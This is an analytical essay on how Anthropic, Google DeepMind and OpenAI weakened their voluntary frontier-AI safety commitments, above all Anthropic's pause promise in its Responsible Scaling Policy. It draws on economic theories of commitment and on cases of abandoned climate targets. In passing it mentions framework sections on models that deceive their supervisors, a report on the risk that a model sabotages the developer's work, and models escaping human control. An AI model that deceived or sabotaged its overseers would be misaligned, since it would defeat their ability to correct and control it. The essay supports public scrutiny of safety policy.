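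Anthropic called this a minor revision, and its public summary describes the change without giving a reason. One plausible reason is that some engineers need access to the systems that handle the weights, and it is very hard to stop a capable person from abusing access that the job requires. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 had also included measures against insider threats, such as a detection programme and limits on each employee's access, and the footnote did not require Anthropic to abandon them. But the edit reduced what Anthropic had to achieve before it could declare the standard met, just as it was about to do so. This is the clearest case of re-decoupling among the three because Anthropic stated no reason for the change and offered no replacement.

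### Google DeepMind's second version

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and replaced it on 4 February 2025, the same day Google deleted its pledge on weapons. The second version was stricter in some respects. It recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, whereas the first had only described a scale of levels. It also added a section on models that might deceive the people supervising them, and extended the part on biological weapons to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear ones.

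The second version was also looser in two places. The first had set a goal of testing models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress, while the second included regular testing but gave no interval. The second also dropped the autonomy threshold, which a model would have reached if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself. OpenAI stopped tracking the same danger two months later.

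OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in the third version of its own framework. Persuasion is equally hard for both companies to measure, so that difficulty did not force OpenAI to drop it.

### Who compares the versions

Companies could make these edits easy to find by publishing a redline, a copy marked to show every change. Anthropic's updates page lists redlines for version 2.2 and several small updates in 2026, but none for version 2.1, which dropped the promise about defining tests in advance. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a changelog with an entry for every version since 2023, but the company chooses which changes to mention in it.

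Much of the outside checking depends on individuals. Adler's experience working at OpenAI helped him spot the change to fine-tuned models within a day or so of publication. AI Lab Watch compares new frameworks with old ones. Zhu's comparison of consecutive versions is the most systematic of these checks.

Automated trackers can catch unlabelled replacements, like the nine that Zhu found, by saving copies of a page and comparing them. ConductAtlas (2026) did this for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Between 7 and 9 September, the tracker found three modified sentences on the web page and rated the change low in severity because it affected only layout and links. However, the number of modified sentences is a poor guide to importance, since Anthropic excluded insiders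 with a single footnote.

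## Making the promise depend on rivals: Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic softened several parts of its Responsible Scaling Policy between October 2024 and May 2025, but it kept its promise to pause if the required safeguards were not ready. Under the second version of the policy, Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if the model was well short of the capability thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment had confirmed that they were sufficient.

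Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this pause commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models only if it has a clear lead over its rivals or if those rivals all have strong safeguards. Its policy had always contained a competitor clause, a term that loosens a developer's duties because of what rivals do, but the clause began as a footnote about emergencies.

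### From a footnote to the main rule

The footnote in the first version, from September 2023, described an "extreme emergency" in which Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially. This would apply if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would first consult governments, and it would publish its reasons as far as possible. A commercial competitor that launched products carelessly would have fallen far short of this description.

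Under Version 2, of October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards even without an emergency if another frontier developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic's marginal risk, meaning the risk its model added to what other models already posed, would then be small. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, but required its own safeguards to stay stronger than the rival's.

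| Policy | When the clause applies | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP version 1, September 2023 | A reckless actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments; publish the case as far as possible |
| RSP version 2, October 2024 | Another frontier developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk; press the US government to regulate |
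| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Adjust its required safeguards | Confirm the facts; announce the change; add no meaningful risk; stay more protective than the rival |
| RSP version 3, February 2026 | Always, unless Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | Go ahead without the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | Keep its ASL-3 protections; publish reports on the risks |

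Until 2026, a developer had to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a dangerous rival. Under version 3, Anthropic can proceed unless it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that its rivals are careful. Uncertainty about what other companies are doing now removes a duty that it used to leave in place.

### What version 3 dropped, kept and added

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund called the new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet. They wrote that the old policy set out the measures needed to keep risk at an acceptable level, and that Anthropic had committed to pause if it fell short. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead divides safety measures into those Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do and those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic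 wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In version 3, Anthropic's commitment to the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons does not depend on rivals. Anthropic promised to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones and to continue checking for jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving forbidden help. Version 3 is firmer here than version 2, whose competitor clause could have allowed Anthropic to lower these protections.

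The recommendations to industry cover what earlier versions would have dealt with through ASL-4 and higher levels. For models that can greatly speed up AI research, a developer should be able to make a strong case that even a leading state could not steal the weights and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thought this would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. The developer should also be able to stop its own staff, including its chief executive, from misusing its models. Anthropic can fall short of these demanding standards without breaking its policy.

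One of the two kinds of document Anthropic added is a Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months. The report covers what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections are in place, and why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high but defends going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if that argument plays a major role.

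The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security and other safety work, with target dates. Anthropic called these public goals, not hard commitments, and said it would grade itself on them. It also promised to try not to make goals easier merely because it could not reach them.

The two documents could tell outsiders much more than the old policy did, but neither can stop a launch, as the pause commitment could.

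### The research threshold that was getting harder to rule out

Version 2.1 had set two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would then have to describe the risk that the model might pursue its own aims and explain how it had reduced that risk. A model reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capabilities. Anthropic would then need at least ASL-4 security, which had to withstand state-backed attackers.

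On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

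AI R&D-4 was unlikely to force a pause, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and the sabotage report met much of what the threshold would have required. The higher threshold had more demanding requirements. Nobody has shown that Anthropic expected to reach it within months, but the company wrote when it announced version 3 that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". It also warned that the strongest measures in the old policy might prove impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's view that its fifth level of security was "currently not possible".

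By its own account, Anthropic changed the rule because it expected compliance to become very hard. The new text allows it to continue where the old one would have required a pause, and adds no equally strong requirement. This is anticipatory re-decoupling, although Anthropic gave fuller reasons than Google did for deleting its weapons pledge or OpenAI did for making audits optional. But the announcement never mentioned pausing, so readers had to open the policy to learn how Anthropic's best-known promise had changed.

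### When Anthropic owes a delay

Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which rivals' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defined as those that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- **Anthropic in the lead.** Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
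- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It must delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.
- **General upleveling.** A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

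Suppose Anthropic and a rival finish equally capable, highly advanced models in the same month. The rival's classifiers are easy to trick, and its security would not stop a competent criminal gang. Anthropic is not in the lead, so it does not have to delay for that reason. Its competitors do not all have strong safeguards either, because this rival's are weak. The rival also has no better safeguard for Anthropic to copy.

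The policy therefore does not require Anthropic to delay, even if several other companies are being very careful. Anthropic still has to keep its ASL-3 protections and report on the risks, and it may choose to delay anyway.

Anthropic's duty to delay is limited even when it is ahead of its rivals. If it needs ten months to build adequate safeguards but is only four months ahead, it must delay for less than four months, because the duty ends once its lead is no longer significant. It could then release the model more than six months before the safeguards were ready.

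Both delay rules also depend on evidence that is hard to get. Anthropic admitted that it would often not know enough to tell which situation it was in and would have to use its judgement. When a competitor hides its progress, Anthropic is less able to get "clear evidence" of a lead. It is also harder to show that every competitor is careful if any of them hides its safeguards.

### The collective-action argument

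Anthropic defended the change with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The total risk of a catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. If one careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace.
3. A careful developer at the frontier makes the others safer, through its research, its example and its influence on policy.
4. An unconditional promise to pause can therefore increase the total risk.

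A developer's own share of the risk can be large even though the total depends on everyone. A company with the most capable model may be adding a danger that nobody else yet poses, and its model is no less likely to escape human control because its rivals are careless. Anthropic accepted part of this in version 3, where it promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is limited.

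A lone pause removes one source of risk, so it does harm only if it makes the remaining companies sufficiently more dangerous. The argument therefore depends on how much a careful developer influences the others. Suppose, for illustration, that one careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, two careless companies have a 3% chance each, and the chances are independent. The total risk is about 6.9%. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 5.9%. For the pause to increase the total risk, each careless company's risk would have to rise from 3% to more than about 3.5%.

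Anthropic wrote that if responsible developers stopped, they would lose their ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Holden Karnofsky, who promoted this kind of policy before he joined Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him, but that he was less certain a partial pause would help. He held this doubt years before the promise began to constrain the company, so he did not invent it just to excuse version 3.

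Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises the same concern in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer, replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead over China is larger than Amodei acknowledges and that the worry is manageable. He also asked Amodei to state whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. This is a good question because someone who objects only to pausing alone should be willing to answer yes.

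The argument is also much weaker for short pauses than for long ones. A company that waits three years for security against hostile states might lose its place at the frontier and its research staff, but one that waits six weeks to repair its classifiers will lose neither. Anthropic's reasoning could justify an exception for pauses long enough to ruin a developer's position, but version 3 removed the general duty to pause, even for short periods.

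There is some evidence that a careful developer influences others. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and that some companies later built comparable classifiers against biological weapons. Amodei says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general process a race to the top, and says it works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others.

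Mowshowitz objects that a company racing to build superintelligence to set a good example also encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, Mowshowitz concluded that the core business plan was to have AI improve itself, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals without this. If he is right, Anthropic has a commercial reason to stay at the frontier whether or not its presence there makes anyone safer.

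Amodei's best reply is that Anthropic has often accepted costs. When the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among Anthropic's failings, Amodei answered with examples that Mowshowitz summarised in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, including very strict filters on biology questions, a delay to the Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these had been costly, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases. The examples show that Anthropic sometimes gives up revenue for safety, but the argument depends on how much more dangerous its rivals would be without Anthropic, which the examples can't show.

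If rivals copied Anthropic's promise to pause, they may also follow it in withdrawing that promise. Once every leading company will slow down only if the others are careful, each can wait for the others to go first. Anthropic hopes that conditional commitments will help prevent a race to the bottom among companies that can prove they are careful. Two companies that could inspect each other's safeguards might both agree to pause, but they would have to reveal far more than they do now.

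Even if all the premises are true, they show only that an unconditional promise can increase risk. Anthropic's promise was already conditional. A clause in version 2 of its policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor's recklessness put the world in serious danger, although version 3 described the previous policy as reducing Anthropic's own risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That exception covered much of the situation the argument describes, so Anthropic needed another reason to turn it into the general rule. It gave two: models' abilities had proved too ambiguous to compare with fixed thresholds, and governments had been slow to act.

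### Was dropping the promise more honest?

 

Some readers of the RSP understood the promise to pause as firm because Anthropic's staff had described it to them that way. One wrote after the rewrite that nearly every employee they had discussed the RSP with had called it an explicit commitment, unlike vaguer assurances about not advancing AI capabilities, and had invited them to hold Anthropic to it. This reader made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed consistent over time. Another reader disagreed, because Karnofsky's 2024 report had recommended commitments like those in the RSP.

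These are one person's recollections of private conversations, and the company's published text did include a clause about competitors in a footnote. But few people would expect a footnote to matter more than the promise it qualified, especially if employees had told them to rely on that promise.

Defenders of the change say that withdrawing a promise is more honest than keeping one the company cannot fulfil. Anthropic similarly wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, so it chose to acknowledge the problem openly. This counts in its favour, because if it had quietly set a low standard for ASL-4, it could have claimed for years to be honouring the pause commitment, and outsiders would have found the change much harder to detect.

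However, Anthropic could have kept this promise. It may be unable to build security against the most capable states by itself, but it had promised only to pause if it lacked the required safeguards. It could always have paused, though doing so might have been ruinously expensive and perhaps bad for the world. Anthropic also wrote that it had recognised from the start that one company might be unable to build some later safeguards, and that it had hoped governments would coordinate by then, which they had not done.

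Being open about a withdrawal also doesn't help people who have already relied on the promise. Some may have taken a job at Anthropic or defended it to legislators because it had promised to stop, and they cannot easily undo that. The honest course would have been to say in 2023 that Anthropic would keep the promise only if governments and rivals did their part.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised version 3 four times in its first five months. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, clarified the threshold for automated research. Readers had noticed that "two years of progress in one" could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the rate of improvement, which is the harder condition to meet because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

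Anthropic said on its policy page that this did not significantly change the substance, but in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to match what it had intended. In Version 3.1, Anthropic also stated that it remained free to pause in situations that Appendix A does not cover, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so. This adds no duty, because any company is free to pause.

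Version 3.2, of 29 April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over external reviews. Version 3.3, of 26 May, made the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons easier to meet in one respect and harder in another. The weapon a model helps create now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, whereas in February it had to be far more destructive. But in February the model only had to give "significant" help to a team, for example one with experts and moderate resources. It must now be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that saved such a team a great deal of time without replacing the specialist could have met the old condition on help but would fail the new one.

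Version 3.4, dated 8 July, changed the research threshold again to exclude cases where AI tools only keep AI progress at its former speed. If progress would otherwise have slowed by half, such tools would double its rate compared with a world without them, but this would not count towards the threshold. Anthropic said that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend might simply continue.

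The new text gives two ways to meet the threshold. In one, Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other, Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the baseline rate. If the baseline is a ninefold improvement in a year, models would have to improve 81-fold in a year, which is two years' progress at the baseline rate. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and likely that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

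In its August Risk Report, Anthropic assessed the models it had on 15 July, a week after its new definition of the threshold took effect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Anthropic explained its reason for the change, and four months later it declared that it had met the revised threshold, so the change did not put the threshold out of reach. Both facts make the timing less suspicious than it would look alone.

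Some smaller changes reduced scrutiny inside the company. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that separate internal reviewers would comment on each Risk Report, but in version 3.4 it promises only to seek comprehensive internal feedback. All staff with regular clearance were to see the full reports, but since July Anthropic has only had to show them to at least 200 employees and give the rest a lightly redacted version. It cited the sensitivity of some of the information and the company's growth. In the same revision, it promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

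### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

Investors were the first to learn that Anthropic had reached the research threshold. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

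On 10 November Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because version 3.4 allows Anthropic to act on progress it expects. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

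Outsiders had already been arguing about whether Anthropic was late. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the unredacted version that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models of 15 July had not crossed the threshold. By 6 November, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

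Outsiders cannot settle the matter from public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them. His reason is fair, but if rivals withhold similar evidence for similar reasons, Anthropic will rarely have the "clear" or "strong" evidence about them that would oblige it to delay.

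On the eve of Anthropic's listing, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its RSP, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's AI-written summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The prospectus and the policy together identify that part as the automated research threshold. Under version 3.4, reaching it commits Anthropic to the following plans:

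- carry out ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models;
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their internal workings and by testing whether its own checks can be fooled;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established bug bounty programmes combined;
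- report on this work, subject to external review.

Anthropic had started on this list well before November, launching the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it also completed a related goal on jailbreaks on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system and compared it with bounties run between April and September. That comparison covered only its classifiers for biological weapons, whereas the plan in the policy refers to deployment safeguards in general.

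None of the plans requires Anthropic to stop training or releasing models, so only Appendix A could require a delay. It could do so if Anthropic were in the lead, but Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, and OpenAI had just released GPT-6.2 Astra. It could also do so if competitors were careful, but Anthropic would need strong evidence about the safeguards of every company close behind it. In the filing, Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

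Under the old policy, version 2.2, a similar finding would have required at least ASL-4 security, though that version defined dramatic acceleration somewhat differently. Anthropic would have had to build that security, pause, or publicly invoke its competitor clause and explain why a rival's recklessness justified weaker protection. Under version 3.4, comparable security is a recommendation to the industry, although Anthropic must discuss in its Risk Reports whether it is meeting that recommendation. The next report is due by February 2027.

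## Why commitments loosen when they start to cost

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly made their safety promises when keeping them required little sacrifice, and loosened them once that sacrifice had grown or was about to. A company can make a promise sincerely and still break it several years later, even if its goals haven't changed, because breaking it has become its best choice.

### Time inconsistency

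Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government that always picks the best policy for the moment can end up with worse results than one that follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, society would be better off if nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people believed a government promise never to build dams there, they would stay away. But everyone knows that once the houses exist, it will make sense to protect them, so people build there anyway and the government then builds the dams.

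Patents raise the same difficulty. A government offers inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage invention. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could use it freely, so the government benefits from breaking its promise.

In the two-period version of the argument, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and the result is worth S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) to society. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends partly on the policy they expect later. A government that plans everything at the start chooses π₂ so that

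∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The last term, which begins with ∂x₁/∂π₂, is the effect that expecting the policy has on people's earlier decisions. A government that waits until the second period to choose leaves this term out, because x₁ has already happened. It may still weigh the entire future correctly, so the omission is not short-sightedness. Kydland and Prescott attributed it to the lack of any mechanism that makes the government count the earlier effect.

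An AI developer's promise to pause works similarly. Partly because of the promise, a researcher joins the company and a legislator decides that regulation can wait. Later the company has a model that needs safeguards the company has not built. By then the researcher has moved and the legislator has voted, so the company no longer needs to pause to secure either decision.

If people had foreseen this, as the house-builders do, they would not have relied on the promise. Some people evidently did rely on Anthropic's, either because they misjudged the company or because they expected it to face consequences for breaking its word.

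### The price of breaking a promise

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling described how a penalty for breaking a commitment makes the commitment believable. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he will not go above $16,000. The seller has little reason to believe him, because both of them know he would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than he is willing to pay, so the seller can believe his limit.

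Companies benefit from being bound in this way. Textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. Schelling explained that this right is useful to a company because people are reluctant to lend to it or sign a contract with it if they have no remedy when it fails to deliver.

A company can stake its reputation on a promise that no court will enforce, but only if outsiders can observe both the promise and the outcome. Loopholes weaken the effect, as Schelling argued about threats, and a safety framework that calls for "appropriate" measures has the same problem. He also suggested that lenders may ask for regular instalments rather than one payment at the end because small obligations let them see early whether a borrower keeps their word. OpenAI's pledge of computing power over four years had no interim targets, so outsiders had no missed target to notice.

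The house-buyer's bet isn't fully binding, because the seller could pay the third person to cancel it. AI developers can usually release themselves from a commitment more easily, by amending their own policies.

Put as an inequality, a company that considers only its own costs will keep a promise to hold back a model as long as

cost of delay < lost trust + departing staff + legal penalty

For most voluntary promises, the legal penalty is close to zero.

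Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has promised not to release any model above a certain capability threshold until it has built safeguards, which takes three months. Breaking the promise would cost it $100 million from lost trust and $50 million to replace staff who leave.

| Stage | Cost of a three-month delay | Cost of reneging | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| For three years, no model comes near the threshold | $0 | $150 million | Keeps the promise |
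| A model crosses the threshold while the nearest rival is a year behind | $30 million | $150 million | Delays the release |
| The rival catches up | $600 million | $150 million | Releases the model |

While the company is ahead, most customers will wait, so each month of delay costs only $10 million. Once a rival has an equally good model, customers switch to it, and each month of delay costs $200 million. The promise seems reliable for three years, but the company abandons it in the month the rival catches up, even though nobody there has changed their mind about safety. The company would still accept a two-week delay, because that would cost about $100 million.

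The same figures show why a company might loosen a rule early. Suppose it is sure that its next model will cross the threshold. Rewording the policy a year ahead would cost it only $80 million, because critics cannot yet point to a model that the old text would have stopped. Leaving the policy alone would cost $150 million if the rival catches up and $30 million if not. At a 25% chance of the rival catching up, waiting costs $60 million on average, so the company keeps its policy. At 50%, waiting costs $90 million on average, so the company rewrites it. This is anticipatory re-decoupling, and it can happen before any outsider knows that the rule was about to constrain the company.

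Most companies presumably also care about the harm that a safeguard would prevent. This concern adds to the cost of reneging, on the right-hand side of the inequality. If the company in the example valued preventing that harm at $500 million, it would delay for the full three months even if its rival were level with it.

### Five explanations and what each predicts

An AI developer may weaken a safety commitment when delay becomes more damaging to it or when breaking the commitment becomes less damaging. People who follow AI companies usually blame one of five causes, each of which should leave different evidence.

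| Explanation | What it changes | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Delay costs more | Companies loosen rules as rivals draw level, and keep them while they have a long lead |
| A change of government | Penalties shrink, or state contracts become more attractive | Several companies loosen rules soon after the change, and few do so before it |
| Investors and stock listings | Delay costs more | Rules loosen before funding rounds and listings, or after shareholders complain |
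| Loss of the staff who cared | Fewer people are left to object or resign | Departures come before the loosening |
| Real learning about risk | The company revises its estimate of the harm that the rule prevents | Rules change in both directions, with evidence, even at companies under little pressure |

A change of government is the weakest general explanation of the AI cases. It might explain why Google deleted its weapons pledge when it did, soon after President Trump took office, but OpenAI and Anthropic had begun loosening their commitments before he was elected. By the end of October 2024, OpenAI had removed its ban on military uses and left its Superalignment team badly short of chips, and Anthropic had widened its competitor clause.

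Departures are harder to interpret, because a resignation can explain a change only if it came first. At OpenAI, the Superalignment team's shortage of chips reportedly got worse after Ilya Sutskever lost his influence, but Jan Leike resigned only after managers had refused the team's requests.

Competition is the explanation with the most direct support, because OpenAI and Anthropic wrote it into their rules. Anthropic's collective-action argument and Google's case for its new principles also rely on it. But a company's stated reason is only partial evidence of its motive, and a company looks better if it blames reckless rivals than if it admits it wants the revenue.

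Investor pressure is hard to separate from competition, since investors often object because a company is falling behind its rivals. Google was publicly listed long before it made its pledge, so being listed cannot explain why it dropped the pledge. Anthropic rewrote its policy in the same year it went public, which suggests that investors influenced the change but doesn't prove it.

Learning explains some individual edits well, such as OpenAI's new method of judging safeguards. But most of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and learning explains that overall direction less well.

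Three companies are too few to show how much each cause contributes. Corporate climate targets provide a much larger sample, at least for studying the consequences a company faces when it abandons a voluntary promise.

### Climate targets that disappeared

In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*, 2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu studied what happened when 1,041 firms' emissions targets ended in 2020. They used data from CDP, a large database of companies' own climate disclosures. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the firm's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought.

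Of these firms, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8.5%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) had stopped reporting on their targets before the final results were due, without having met them. Jiang and colleagues call these targets "disappeared". The sample excluded firms that had left the database, so all 320 were still answering CDP's other questions.

Finnair, the Finnish national airline, is one example. Its climate target for 2020 was missing from its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). By then, the airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

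Some firms replaced their disappeared targets with more ambitious ones, so not every disappearance is a broken promise. But by their own figures, firms would have missed 63% of the disappeared targets that called for an absolute cut in emissions. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020.

Firms rarely publicized bad news. Twelve issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the firms that failed, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. The press covered three of the 88 failures and none of the targets that disappeared.

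Failure also brought no clear penalty. Share prices showed no significant reaction in the three days around the release of the information. Media sentiment and overall environmental ratings did not worsen significantly, and shareholder proposals on the environment did not increase, though one rating agency did mark down firms that had missed unambitious targets. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had both improved when firms first announced their targets, so in terms of the inequality, firms gained something by making the promise and lost almost nothing by dropping it.

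Only three of the failures reached the press, and the firms involved, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, had all admitted them. In the days around the articles about FedEx and Kraft Heinz, their shares fell by 4.2% and 5.8% respectively, relative to what the market would predict, and both firms faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two share prices are weak evidence, since other news could have moved them. But if the pattern is general, a firm does better to say nothing about a missed target than to admit missing it.

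The study is limited because it relies on what firms reported about themselves and because firms with 2020 targets had better environmental records than others in the database. With only 88 failures, it could have missed a small penalty for reneging, so its results are better evidence that any penalty was small than that there was none.

### BP's pledge to produce less oil

BP gave up a climate promise in stages, so both sides of the inequality are visible. On 4 August 2020, BP announced in *From International Oil Company to Integrated Energy Company* that "production declines by 40% by 2030". Later in the release, it used the phrase "is expected to reduce", which reads more like a forecast than a promise. But the production cut was central to the strategy, and Bernard Looney, the chief executive, called the new direction "unstoppable" in an interview with Fortune.

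BP planned to cut oil and gas production from 2.6 million barrels a day in 2019 to 1.5 million in 2030, counting gas as its equivalent in oil. In February 2023 it raised the 2030 target to 2 million, about 25% below the 2019 level, Argus Media reported. Two years later it raised the target again, to between 2.3 and 2.5 million, only 4–12% below the 2019 level. BP was already producing 2.36 million, according to Argus Media's *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset* (2025). In a footnote to *Growing shareholder value* (2025), BP retired every aim and target first announced on 4 August 2020.

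Keeping the original pledge had become very expensive. Energy prices surged after Russia invaded Ukraine, and BP raised its own oil price forecast for 2030 by $10, to $70 a barrel. At that price, the 500,000 barrels a day it restored in 2023 would bring in about $12.8 billion a year. BP stood to gain less than that, because part of the output is gas and the figure excludes production costs, but even a fraction would be a large sum to give up.

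Weakening the pledge seems to have done BP little harm. Its shares rose 5.4% on the day of the first cut, according to RTÉ's *BP makes record profit in 2022, boosts oil spending*, though the same announcement included a record profit, a higher dividend and a $2.75 billion share buyback. BP had not asked shareholders to approve the change, but at the next annual meeting 90% of them voted to re-elect the chairman, Morningstar reported, and a resolution calling for stricter targets got less than 17% of the vote. The shares fell 1.7% on the afternoon of the 2025 announcement.

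Of the five explanations, competition and investors fit BP best. Between Looney's arrival and the first cut, BP's shares stayed roughly flat while Shell's rose 17% and Exxon's nearly 80%. According to the Irish Examiner's *BP drops oil and gas output reduction target*, three people with knowledge of the matter said Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss, dropped the output target to regain investors' confidence. Elliott, an investment firm known for pressing companies to change course, built a 5% stake in BP and pushed it to sell clean-energy assets.

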